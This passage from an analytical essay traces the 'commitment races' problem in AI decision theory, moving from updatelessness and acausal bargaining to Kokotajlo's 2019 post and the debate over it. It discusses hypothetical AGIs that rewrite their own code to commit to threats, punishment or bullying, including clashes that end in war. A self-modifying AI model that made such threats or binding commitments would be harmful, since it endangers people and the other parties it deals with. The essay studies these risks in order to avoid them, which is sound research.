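An agent using the same method also refuses a different demand, known as XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends you a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is going to strike you, or you will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there will be no disaster, so a follower of EDT pays. Suppose the disaster has a 1% probability and the letter asks for $1,000. Someone whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, and so loses $990 on average. Someone whose policy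 is to refuse gets the letter only when the disaster is coming, and pays nothing. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so Demski's agent learns to refuse.

The case for refusing is unusually clear here because the sender has no power over the disaster. A real threatener does have that power, and an agent that simply compares policies will refuse only if refusing makes the threat less likely. If the threatener's rule is already fixed, the agent will give in whenever punishment would be worse for it than meeting the demand, just as it plants flowers for a creator whose rule is fixed. So being updateless does not by itself make an agent ignore threats. The outcome still depends on whose policy responds to whose, a question Dai and Yudkowsky had failed to settle in 2009.

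### Cooperation across a multiverse

Agents that cannot communicate might also help one another. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), by the decision theory researcher Caspar Oesterheld, is the fullest treatment of that possibility. It starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2. Answering D gives the player who chooses it $5, so it pays that player $5 more than C whatever the others do. But if everyone answers D, each gets $5, while if everyone answers C, each gets $38.

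The letter also tells the players that they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Hofstadter argued that each should then answer C, since the others will probably reach the same conclusion, and he called this reasoning superrationality. The players do not have to be very similar. If answering C makes each of the other nineteen more likely to answer C by d, it brings $38d in expected gifts, which exceeds the $5 forgone when d is above about 0.13. With only one other player, no degree of similarity would be enough, because that player could give at most $2.

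Oesterheld combined this with the hypothesis that the universe, or a collection of universes, is vast enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things. He described an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can further its own goal by 1, or found a happy society that produces art and science, which would further the goals of distant agents by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about interesting things may live among plenty of them, surrounded by misery it could easily relieve. If their reasoning is similar enough, each should help the other's cause, because doing so makes it more likely that the other does the same. An agent can also have reason to help those who can't help it in return, because its decision is also correlated with the decisions of agents who can.

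None of these agents gains by deciding first, which makes this the cooperative counterpart of an acausal threat. They can still conflict over how much weight to give each other's goals. Oesterheld argued that they should all maximise the same weighted sum, with weights that give everyone equal gains, though he admitted that gains are difficult to compare between agents with different values. Two agents who settled on different weights would each think the other was taking too much. An agent that could fix its own weights in advance and make the others adapt would have the same motive to do so as a driver who locks her steering wheel.

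Oesterheld titled two of his sections "Lack of knowledge is evidential power". Once you know the other players' answers, your own answer is no longer evidence about theirs, so you lose your reason to cooperate. He therefore argued that agents should be updateless to some degree. Agents that learn facts by calculation need a version of updatelessness that also covers the results of calculations, which nobody had in 2009.

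### A weak agent designing a stronger one

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at MIRI, put forward such a version in 2016. He began with agents that rewrite themselves. A CDT agent that knows it will face Newcomb's problem would commit beforehand to taking only the closed box, so that the predictor fills it. Decision theorists call the resulting agent "son of CDT", and any theory X likewise has a "son of X". Garrabrant found the idea unsatisfying because we may understand the son much less well than the parent.

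Updatelessness seemed more principled, but it was hard to extend to calculations. If the results of calculations count as observations, an updateless agent must somehow ignore them while it works out the best policy, which is itself a calculation. Garrabrant proposed giving the part of the agent that picks the policy a small, fixed amount of computation. This part treats whatever it can work out within that limit as known, and the results of harder calculations as things it might observe later. The policy it picks specifies what to do for each possible result. Such a policy amounts to a program, so a weak agent chooses the program it will run once it has become stronger.

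Garrabrant then noticed that any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is already in this position. Its later self follows a policy that its earlier self chose before doing the later calculations. The two ideas are therefore equivalent, and an AI might become updateless about calculations even if nobody designed it to be. Its builders would still have determined, perhaps unknowingly, how much it could calculate before fixing its policy.

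Dai replied that he had proposed something similar in 2011 on a decision theory mailing list. He called it UDT2, and it was the third version of his theory. Under UDT 1.0, an agent picks the best action for each possible observation separately, judging by its original beliefs. Its actions can then be poorly coordinated, because the best response to one observation may depend on how it would respond to another. Under UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the best complete policy, covering every observation at once, and then acts on it. Under UDT2, it chooses among programs instead of lists of responses, and it also decides how long to think about the choice.

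Dai saw a problem with that last step. The initial process may estimate so poorly that it chooses a terrible policy if it gets too little time, but with too much time it may learn facts that weaken its position in acausal bargaining, such as what other agents have committed to. He wrote that when several groups are building AIs, each has a reason to give its initial process less time than would otherwise be best, so that its AI commits sooner and the others have to account for its commitments. He called this a "costly arms-race situation" and said he would like to avoid it but did not know how.

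That last step turned a trade-off into a race. A lone agent also has to decide how long to think, but it bears the cost of any mistake itself and has no reason to hurry more than suits it. Suppose instead that there are two builders, that committing before the other gains a builder 3 at the other's expense, and that the errors due to haste cost 2. One builder's payoffs are then:

| | The other is patient | The other is hasty |
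|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | −3 |
| Hasty | +1 | −2 |

Each builder does better by 1 by being hasty, whatever the other does, so both are hasty and lose 2, when both could have had 0 by being patient. If haste reduced a builder's payoff by 4 instead, each would do better by being patient and there would be no race. If two hasty commitments were also likely to collide, the bottom right-hand figure would fall below −3 and the game would become Chicken. Dai's argument therefore depends on how the advantage of going first compares with the damage from thinking too little, and he gave no estimate of either.

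Kokotajlo very probably had this exchange in mind when he wrote, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), that people had been thinking about the problem "since at least 2016". He credited Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with having already described the version that involves logical updatelessness and acausal bargaining. Dai's reply contains every element of the problem Kokotajlo described: several agents, a gain from committing early, and policies made worse by the hurry. Kokotajlo later changed the date to 2009.

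Other participants in the 2016 discussion were less worried, or had different concerns. One proposed leaving the thinking time as an adjustable parameter and trying to prove that an agent does well if the parameter is set high enough. Such a proof might show what an agent could achieve with the right setting, though not how to find that setting. Another asked why anyone who trusted X's decisions, including its decision to replace itself, should distrust son of X, and thought that several other problems in building safe AI were much more pressing. The point about trust holds for an agent on its own, but good decisions by each of two agents do not guarantee a good result for either. In the table above, each builder decides correctly given its situation and both still end up worse off.

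A third participant questioned the approach from the start, arguing that agents that coordinate by running the same calculation stop coordinating as soon as one has more computing power than another. This person thought it better to give the various versions of an agent the same fixed values and let them cooperate as unrelated agents do. Dai asked how anyone knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so generally. It seemed possible to him, but he had not seen anyone show it.

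### How long to calculate

The two texts from 2017 on this question are about a single agent. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, asked how an agent could hand control to a more powerful successor and still have that successor do what the agent wanted. An agent that knows all of mathematics and learns only about the outside world can write down its policy once, as a simple table that all its later selves can follow without thinking. An agent that also learns mathematics must instead delegate to a later self that it does not fully understand, much as people would with an AI that had become more capable than they were. Garrabrant wanted a centre of control that was simple enough for the early agent to understand and still in charge of the later one. His text explains why an early commitment by a limited agent is likely to be poor, but it does not describe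 a race or a choice about when to commit.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted in December 2017, deals directly with timing. Demski's agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs buy and sell statements, and the prices serve as the agent's beliefs. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses its rough early beliefs to select a policy. It then runs the inductor to a much later stage, n, and the policy determines how the better beliefs translate into an action. For example, the agent might select its policy after 1,000 steps and act after 1,000,000.

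Demski tested this on counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. If the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), the agent considers both results possible and pays when asked, because a policy of paying is profitable on average. If it can already compute the digit, it refuses to pay, because it knows that the world in which it would win the prize is impossible. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage makes the method work for easier digits, but the market's probabilities are cruder then, and the agent must consider possibilities that a little more calculation would have ruled out. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off and had no principled way to choose f.

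A case called Agent Simulates Predictor adds a second party to the same trade-off. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with much more computing power than the predictor, and can work out exactly what the predictor will do. If it does this before choosing a policy, it finds that the contents of the closed box are already fixed and takes both boxes. The weaker predictor can foresee this in a general way and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice, it can see that a policy of taking only the closed box will get that box filled, and it sticks to the policy later. The powerful agent does better here by deciding while it is still weak, as Dai's second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have.

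The predictor in this case has no strategy of its own, but Demski also considered two policy-selecting agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought they might cooperate slightly more often than each expected the other to. He noted that this would not be an equilibrium, because each would do better by cooperating a little less. He expected the outcome to change drastically if the agents selected their policies at different stages, and wondered what the game theory would look like. An agent that could choose its own stage would then have a reason to consider the other agent when choosing. Demski did not ask what would happen if both agents did this, so the text describes a trade-off but not a race.

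Demski called the method "a dirty trick". It fails on at least one of his test problems for any choice of f that keeps growing. The policy also stays fixed once selected. A clever policy might let the agent adopt better ones later, but an agent with crude early beliefs is not guaranteed to select a clever policy. Richard Ngo later asked why the agent should not use a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one, and so on. This adds more levels of choice, but the first choice still has to rest on the crudest beliefs.

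One comment on the post connected the trade-off with the older argument about acausal threats. An agent that ignores too many of its calculations may hand over control to beings that we do not think of as existing, because it keeps bargaining with agents that more thought would have shown to be impossible. If it ignores too few, it may lose the benefits of the kind of cooperation that Oesterheld described. Ignoring too many, and so deciding too early, looks like the worse risk because the agent could lose everything it has rather than just an opportunity.

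One can also ask what to calculate first instead of how long to calculate. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, gives an example with two random bits. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 1, a predictor gives you $2, provided you would have paid $1 had it been 0. You may look at the first bit before you choose your policy.

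If you do not look, a policy of paying is worth $0.50 (half of $2 minus half of $1). If you look and see a 1, a policy of paying is worth $1.25, because the prize is now three times as likely as the bill. If you see a 0, that policy would lose you $0.25 on average, so you refuse. Looking first is therefore worth $0.625 overall. Looking helps because the predictor keeps the first bit the same when it asks what you would have done if the second had been different. If the predictor also imagined a different first bit, you would do better to choose your policy before you looked.

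An agent should therefore learn everything that it will not be penalised for knowing before it chooses a policy. In a commitment race, it could study physics or the theory of bargaining for as long as it liked, while avoiding any calculation that revealed what its rivals had decided. If this worked, most of the pressure to commit in ignorance would go away. But mathematical facts are hard to separate from one another. An inductor that can calculate a digit of pi contains many programs that calculate it in different ways, and a predictor that imagines a different digit has no clean way to change them all. Similarly, an agent that studied bargaining in general would learn a good deal about how its rivals bargain. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that these problems are more about controlling what the predictor calculates than about caring about impossible worlds.

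### From trade-off to race

In 2018, Demski used the idea of logical time to analyze situations with several agents. He and others had coined the term in a conference call, and he did not want anyone to define it formally. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) explains it with a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, foresees a loss and makes a different move. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the real one because the real move depends on how the imagined game turned out. Demski wrote that two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time. He added that this may be unwise, because in games like Chicken it is better to be earlier.

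The race in this text therefore runs mostly in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo's. Demski also doubted that there was always a fixed order. An agent can forecast what a much more powerful agent will do, without running its program, by looking at how similar agents behave in similar situations. Such forecasts can be wrong, but two agents can still use them to predict each other fairly well. The weak driver of 2009 made this kind of forecast when she guessed that strong drivers give way, though she could not simulate her opponent.

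Agents that predict each other from similar cases treat even a single meeting as one round in a series. The earlier rounds are simpler versions of the same game, including versions in which both players have had less time to think. This could help them, because players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. But the folk theorem shows that repeated games have a vast range of equilibria, many of which are terrible for everyone. Each player in a repeated game also teaches the other how to respond. As one reply to the post pointed out, a driver in repeated games of Chicken might learn to go straight every time because this teaches the other to swerve.

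Demski stated the race in full in June 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. An updateless agent, he wrote, has an advantage over agents that respond to what they see, because it can bully them or refuse to be bullied. It wants the option of moving first in every game, after working out how everyone else would react. If two such agents meet, each tries to be the first to understand the other's behaviour as a response to its own, and must do so without letting what it learns affect its choice of policy. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

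Demski identified two pressures that make the problem worse. Choosing a complete policy is much harder than choosing an action, because a policy must cover everything that might happen. Yet an agent that wants others to take its policy into account must settle on it quickly and keep it simple enough for them to predict. He compared the agents to people who must write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at one another's, which is close to Schelling's bargaining by letter.

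An agent could in principle escape this problem by adopting an early policy of waiting until it knows more. Demski pointed out that this option is always open, but UDT2 would work well only if the agent's early beliefs were good enough for it to recognise how bad they are. Logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about the quality of their early beliefs. An agent that waited would also need some assurance that its rivals were waiting too, which it could not get without looking at them.

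In the comments, one reader argued that other agents could not exploit an agent for thinking longer. Suppose a clever opponent, expecting you to give way, turns itself into a madman who never swerves. If you are disposed to crash into opponents who became mad for that reason, the plan fails, and a clever opponent would not adopt it. The reader offered a simple program that swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will. Someone else imagined playing against this program as an ordinary human with far less computing power. The human would expect the program to simulate her, discover that she was going straight, and swerve, so she would go straight. The first reader accepted that the program would lose this game. It lacked updatelessness about its own proofs, which Garrabrant and Demski had been trying and failing to define.

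Kokotajlo published his post eight weeks after Demski's. He links to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* and thanks Demski and Dai for their help.

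## The 2019 post and the first replies to it

Demski had described the race as a problem for updateless agents. In *The Commitment Races problem*, posted in August 2019, Kokotajlo extended the problem to any agent that responds only to incentives, and warned that people might build AI systems that fall into such races.

The August post is short and informal. In a note at the top, Kokotajlo describes its contents as "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and he expected readers' comments to lead to a much better version. He was concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and in particular about AGI that can modify itself.

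### The argument in six steps

Kokotajlo did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A consequentialist, in his narrow sense, makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It gives in to a credible threat itself whenever resisting would cost more.
2. Among such agents, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.
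3. "First" refers to what each agent has learned about the others when it chooses, and not to the date on which it chooses.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought for as long as would be best for all of them.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can bind themselves to a conflict that is disastrous for everyone.
6. An AI that can alter its own code can make drastic and lasting commitments far more easily than a person can.

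Moral philosophers often use "consequentialist" more broadly, so that an injustice or a broken promise may itself count as a bad consequence. Kokotajlo wanted to avoid definitions that make everyone a consequentialist. A consequentialist in his sense looks only at its options and ignores whether somebody created them maliciously. It hands its wallet to a robber for the same reason it would throw cargo off a sinking ship. He admitted that the definition was fuzzy.

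Kokotajlo called such agents both bullies and cowards, but acknowledged that they sometimes stand firm. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to give a bully its lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying later. He thought that in ordinary life the stakes are low enough for reputation to decide most cases. The first premise matters when the stakes are very high, or when nobody who matters later will learn how the victim behaved.

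A bully also has to be fairly confident that the other agent will give in. Suppose two agents would otherwise split 12 units of a resource evenly, and one of them can commit to taking 8. It gains 2 units if the other gives in, and loses the 6 it would have had if they fight and destroy everything, so committing is worthwhile only if the probability that the other gives in is above 75%. If the first agent would also lose 10 units of what it already owns in a fight, the threshold rises to about 89%. An agent's belief about its opponent is enough to start a race even if the belief is false, and two agents that are both wrongly confident will fight.

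To illustrate the third premise, suppose one AI makes a commitment in 2040 and another makes one in 2050. If the second AI has learned about the first's commitment, it gives way. If it has never heard of the first AI, neither was first in the relevant sense, and their commitments may clash. But if the first AI foresaw in 2040 what the second would do in 2050, the later commitment has the advantage, because the first AI has already adapted to it. An AI can therefore lose the race by thinking about its rivals, even if it commits ten years before they do.

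*The Commitment Races problem* treats updatelessness as a particularly dangerous case, because becoming updateless is like making a large number of commitments at once. In acausal bargaining, other agents are also predicting an agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

When Dai asked for an example in the comments, Kokotajlo explained that an updateless agent's behavior depends on what it believed when it became updateless. It will make demands if it believed then that some agents would predict them and give in, and it will give in to others if it believed that they had already committed to demands of their own. Becoming updateless therefore preserves any bullying or cowardice that follows from the agent's early beliefs. Kokotajlo did not yet have a clear example of how this would lead to disaster. He had resolved to be updateless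 a few years earlier and was now glad that he had been unable to bind himself, but he could offer only "a nervous feeling" about what might have gone wrong.

Kokotajlo also gave his clearest statement of the fourth premise in a reply. An agent that commits early may do something foolish out of ignorance, but if it waits, it may lack the right commitment when it needs it. If agents could coordinate, they would all do best to commit at some point between these extremes, but each agent gains by committing sooner than that. He called this a collective action problem, like overfishing, where each fisher gains by catching more but all of them end up with fewer fish.

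The commenter Kokotajlo was answering had argued that making a commitment has a serious downside, because it gives up flexibility in a future that nobody can predict well. People are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can break them, so an agent that could not go back on its word should be far more hesitant. This is a good argument that the pressure to commit has to overcome a strong opposing pressure. Kokotajlo accepted this, but neither of them estimated which pressure would be stronger.

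### Two definitions of bullying

To show how commitments might clash, Kokotajlo imagined two AGIs that think for a while about game theory and commitment races. Each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up in all-out war.

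Each of these solutions is a rule for choosing one division from all those the parties could agree on. The Nash rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal the other would accept.

Suppose that the two AIs, A and B, have 12 units of energy to divide and get nothing if they cannot agree. A can use all 12 units, but B has no use for more than 6. The rules then give different answers:

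| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product | A's share of its maximum | B's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 6 | 36 | 50% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8 | 4 | 32 | 67% | 67% |

Both answers are defensible. A supporter of the Nash rule can say that B's limit is irrelevant because it only excludes divisions that give B more than 6, which nobody was proposing. A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can say that an even split gives B everything it could use but gives A only half of what it could use.

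If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, A demands 8 of the 12 units and B demands 6, which makes 14. Each demands 2 more than the other thinks fair, so each regards the other as a bully and starts to punish it. They lose all 12 units, and perhaps much more.

If they had swapped rules, A would have asked for 6 and B for 4, leaving 2 units unclaimed. So a disagreement about fairness leads to war only when each side holds the rule that favours it. If each had picked its rule by tossing a coin long before they met, they would clash a quarter of the time. If B could use all 12 units, both rules would give each of them 6, and they might never discover that they disagreed.

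That makes the war less inevitable than Kokotajlo's story suggests, since his AIs choose their rules years before they know whom they will face. But an AI may well know something general about itself that favors one rule. A, for example, might expect to have more uses for energy than most agents it will meet. An AI that bargains with many others over many things also has many chances to meet one whose rule clashes with its own.

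Both AIs in the example made their commitments to defend themselves, like Parfit's threat-ignorers, and not to exploit anyone. The commitments clashed because the AIs had different ideas of what they were defending themselves against. By the time they met, they were no longer consequentialists in the narrow sense. A could have got 6 by giving in and B could have got 4, and a consequentialist would have taken either over a war. They were consequentialists when they decided to rewrite themselves, but the rewriting removed the cowardice that would have made them give in.

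Kokotajlo wrote that he did not expect disasters of this kind by default, but that the stakes were high enough to deserve far more thought. He was particularly worried about an AGI with human values fighting agents with other values. In that case, he wrote, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that an enemy can hurt an AI by attacking what it values, which in this case would be people instead of paperclips.

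### Three objections that Kokotajlo answered himself

The first objection in *The Commitment Races problem* is that an advanced AI would not make such a stupid commitment, since even a human can foresee the bad outcome and think of a better one. Kokotajlo replied that the AI might have to choose before it is advanced. It would want to influence other agents that may be learning about it, which gives it a motive to commit while it still knows less than we do about some things that matter. He added that even a young AI wiser than people might make mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

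He compared the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. In one version, ending it on turn n gives n + 1 to the player who ends it and n − 1 to the other. The payoffs are therefore 2 and 0 if the game ends on the first turn, and 11 and 9 if it ends on the tenth. But a player who expects the other to stop on the next turn would get only n by waiting, so it is better to stop now. If the players know which turn is the last, the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, and the first player ends the game immediately. Agents deciding how long to think before committing have no agreed last turn, and they often can't tell when a rival is about to commit. The comparison explains why they would want to hurry, but gives little indication of how much.

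The second objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so we might expect them to be rare among AGIs. Kokotajlo gave five reasons for doubt. An AGI can make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, whereas his human example, Inigo Montoya in *The Princess Bride*, devotes his life to revenge only after his father is murdered. AGIs may also find it easier to make their commitments credible, especially to those who can predict them. Some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person. Reputation may restrain them less, because a single threat can be so much worse, or because they don't believe there are other powerful agents who would exploit visible weakness. Lastly, people do make such threats and fight such fights, particularly where there is no government, and we should want AGIs to do better.

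The first two reasons matter most, and they are less secure than they look. An AI that can rewrite itself to make a commitment may be able to rewrite itself again to escape it, so the first edit has to remove either the ability or the wish to make a second. Other agents also have to be able to check that it did. One commenter pointed out that checking the code might not be enough, because an AI could publicly throw away its steering wheel after arranging for a friend to jump in with a new one at the last moment. The same commenter thought that reputation and collusion usually make game theory's predictions wrong, because every game is part of something larger, and expected this to hold for AI as well. This is a fair warning about the model, but a hidden friend also weakens the commitment, since an opponent who suspects the trick has less reason to swerve.

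The third objection is that an AI foolish enough to accept this argument for haste would fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would never become capable of hurting anyone. Kokotajlo answered that we can hope so but should not count on it. A fuller answer would add that going first does win a game of Chicken against an opponent who gives way, so an AI can accept the argument without being generally gullible. Its mistake would be misjudging its opponents, which an otherwise very capable agent could do.

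### Wearing a blindfold

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher whom Kokotajlo had thanked in the post, argued that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, so the other side can defend itself by refusing to learn. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing the other driver throw away their steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away their wheel.

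Wentworth then improved on the idea by suggesting that a driver add a laser scanner that beeps to signal whether the other car has swerved, but not whether it still has a steering wheel. If both drivers do this, they are back in the original game and still have no reason to remove their wheels.

Kokotajlo replied that the scanner is not clearly an improvement. He argued that a driver with a scanner loses to one who wears only a blindfold, so which is better depends on what each driver expects the other to wear. Two drivers could both guess wrong and crash. Wentworth answered that a blindfolded driver can still swerve and has to decide based on what she already believes. Giving up the scanner helps her only if the other driver knows she has done so, which again requires communication.

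With the payoffs used for Chicken earlier, a blindfolded driver goes straight if she thinks the probability that the other will do so is below 0.1. If the other driver can see the blindfold and knows she believes this, he faces the same situation as if she had removed her steering wheel. A blindfolded driver who thinks opponents are more likely to go straight will swerve, and others can exploit that. With blindfolds, the contest therefore depends on what each driver believes beforehand and which of them can show that belief to the other, rather than on steering wheels.

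Wentworth and Kokotajlo disagreed more about agents that can only predict each other. Wentworth thought that either agent could destroy the channel between them by choosing not to simulate the other, so they would bargain only if both expected to gain. Kokotajlo pointed out that the other agent could still simulate the one that refused and adapt to what it found. Refusing to simulate is then itself a commitment, made in the hope that the other agent will see it and adjust.

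Kokotajlo seems right about this. An agent can avoid learning of a threat, but it can't stop another agent from wrongly predicting that it will pay attention, then making the threat and carrying it out. To be safe, it needs its opponents to know that it is not looking, just as Schelling's bargainers had to know that a letter could not arrive in time. Wentworth's objection still narrows the problem, because it shows that a commitment depends on other agents learning of it, and that those agents have some control over whether they do.

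### Committing to decide later

Several readers proposed keeping some commitments but leaving the difficult parts open. Jesse Clifton, who researches conflict between AI systems, suggested separating two things that the post had combined. The first is thinking more, meaning forming better beliefs about the world. The second is equilibrium selection, which means choosing between outcomes that would each be stable once everyone expected it.

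An agent could handle the first problem with a conditional commitment. It would promise that whenever it met a bargaining partner, the two would use their best models at the time to agree on a description of the world, then apply some bargaining solution to it. The agent would not have to understand the world when making the promise. Clifton acknowledged that the second problem would remain, since the agent still has to decide which bargaining solutions it will accept.

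After meeting, the two AIs dividing 12 units of energy could use Clifton's procedure to settle any disagreement about how much energy there was or how much B could use. They would then agree on every fact in the case, but A would still demand 8 units and B would still demand 6.

Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but wanted it to be flexible enough to deal with agents that use somewhat different procedures. Some agents might be perfectly cooperative and still have reasons for not wanting to agree on a description of the world. He also said he still felt "burned" by commitments that had seemed good to him but turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

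In response, Clifton proposed a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that would generate and examine arguments without a fixed end point. The agent would follow its procedure unless its counterpart's reasons convinced the module that it should do otherwise. Kokotajlo liked the idea, on the condition that the module was neither a coward nor a bully. He thought it should reason about universal principles and Schelling points (outcomes people settle on without communicating because they stand out), rather than about which conclusion would have the best expected results.

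This condition is hard to meet because the module has to respond to good arguments but not to pressure, and a clever opponent will present pressure as an argument. An opponent might give a legitimate reason to accept the Nash rule, such as that it ignores irrelevant options. But the opponent might instead say, "You should accept the Nash rule because I have bound myself to fight anyone who doesn't." This is a threat, but it is also true, so it would also affect the decision of a module concerned with consequences. Clifton did not claim to know how to build such a module, but said that one should at least formalise these commitments and see whether they came with any guarantees.

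A later commenter thought conditions could solve more of the problem. An agent can add a clause such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X" without having thought of X, if agents who care about X can predict how it would react to learning about X. Kokotajlo replied that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and somebody has to choose the conditions. That takes time, and an agent considering possible exceptions may discover that a certain type of opponent will threaten it whatever it does. If the agent is a coward, it will then add an exception for that opponent.

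The commenter replied that only a badly built AI would do this, and that no agent that reliably takes one box in Newcomb's problem ever should. Kokotajlo pointed out that a follower of EDT reliably takes one box and would still give in. The commenter accepted the correction but argued that updateless theories already have to solve this problem, so allowing exceptions makes it no harder. That may be true, but nobody had solved the problem for updateless theories.

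Another reader asked why an agent could not just commit to working out the best game theory and following it, using its best current definition of bullying and an escape clause for considerations it had honestly failed to think of. The reader then found problems with this. A buyer might announce that the deal is off if the seller thinks about it for more than ten computing cycles, which would limit the seller to choices worked out in advance. In acausal trade, a distant agent might simulate you for only 100 cycles, and would never know that you recognised your mistake on the 101st.

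For encounters in person, the reader suggested that an AI that had punished someone by mistake should apologize afterward. It would pay compensation and make a sacrifice to prove that it was not simply changing its rules to suit itself. This could limit the damage from a small punishment, but it would not help two AIs that had already destroyed what they were bargaining over.

The same reader assumed that an enormously intelligent AI would think very carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo found this rule plausible but saw no reason why every AI that people build would follow it. Thinking about acausal trade is also, in some sense, already taking part in it, since other agents may be predicting those thoughts. He considered the reader's proposals fairly similar to the ones he favoured. But they might have undiscovered flaws, and people would still have to make sure that an AI adopted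 even a perfect proposal.

### Acting as though one had committed earlier

Another participant thought that UDT removed the need to hurry. Suppose you meet a blackmailer and realise that, if you had considered this sort of situation beforehand with your current intelligence, you would have committed to refusing. On this view, you should then refuse, and you get the benefit of an early commitment without having had to make one when you were less capable.

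The participant described a life as a tree that branches at every observation or decision that, as far as you originally knew, could have gone differently. Ideally, you would plan for the entire tree in advance. Since that is too much work, you wait to see which branch you are on and then work out the action the complete plan would have specified there.

Kokotajlo asked what it means to consider a situation beforehand with your current intelligence. That intelligence includes what you have learned, such as how often people make threats and who is likely to make them. If you keep too much of this knowledge when you imagine the earlier moment, you will conclude that threats are coming anyway and plan to give in. If you remove too much, you will commit yourself to things that look stupid in retrospect. He had come across several methods for deciding how much to keep, and recalled that each had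 failed in one of these two ways.

His objection is about the same trade-off Demski faced when choosing how long to run an inductor before selecting a policy. Delaying the calculation saves work, but the agent still has to specify which of its beliefs the calculation may use. The participant agreed that the full calculation would also be impractical, and that real agents would rely on experience, which weakens their bargaining position but makes them more capable generally.

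Dai wanted to leave more of the question to the AI. He distinguished two approaches. In the decision-theoretic approach, people work out how to handle commitment races and build the answer into an AI. In the approach he called metaphilosophical, people study how they themselves become less confused about such a problem, and teach an AI to do the same. He asked what the point of a superintelligent AI would be if it couldn't work out questions like this for us. Kokotajlo agreed with the general direction.

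Even if builders hand the question over to an AI that will eventually understand commitment races, it can still make a bad commitment before then, so they would at least have to keep it from binding itself too early. The AI would also need to do its philosophy without learning too much about its rivals, or be able to ignore what it had learned.

Dai found another possible remedy in his own remark from the 2009 thread that if an agent cuts back on computing power, its opponents may cut back too. Agents whose decisions are correlated might therefore avoid a race to think as little as possible. In the earlier example of two AI builders, if each builder expects the other to make the same choice with probability r, patience is worth 3r − 3 and haste is worth 1 − 3r, so patience is better when r is above two thirds.

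That is a lot of similarity to expect from two groups that may have different goals and methods, and it helps only builders who take such correlations into account. Dai himself thought it would be "a really hairy thing" to have to use reasoning like this to decide how long an AI should think.

### Whether bargaining matters next to power

The participant who defended UDT also doubted that the whole problem was very important, arguing that blackmail has limits. If I can cause you at most X units of harm, even the best blackmailer can only push you into actions that leave you within X of your best outcome. Suppose your best outcome is worth 100 and I can do you at most 5 units of harm. You will never do anything for me that leaves you with less than 95. So I gain little from blackmail if I am weak, and if I am very strong, I can probably get what I want without your help.

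On this argument, blackmail matters only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them. The participant thought both conditions unlikely, except in acausal trade between universes, which they were sceptical about anyway.

Kokotajlo agreed that power is very useful and probably more desirable than skill at bargaining. He also accepted that one AI on Earth might become so much more powerful than the others that bargaining would hardly matter. But he thought that agents able to make commitments might still do so, and that they would be under pressure to make them early, "while they are stupider", taking more risk than was good for the group as a whole. Acausal bargaining would remain a worry even with a single dominant AI.

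The argument about X is sound within its scope and puts a useful limit on what threats can achieve. Its weak point is the claim that destruction is unlikely to be much easier than creation. Burning down a house takes far less effort than building one, and nothing about software obviously reverses that. The argument also limits only what a blackmailer can gain, while the post was mainly about what everyone can lose when commitments clash. In the dispute over 12 units of energy, for example, A stood to gain only 2.

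The commenter who had stressed flexibility thought that knowledge would decide the race, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its commitments well can choose better ones and gives up less by making them. On this view, agents are competing to understand more, and the stronger agent will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge was part of the race but denied that knowing more always means having more power. He argued that if an agent that knows nothing commits itself to a plan that benefits it, with war as the alternative, a cowardly agent that knows enough to see this will go along with the plan.

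### The folk theorem

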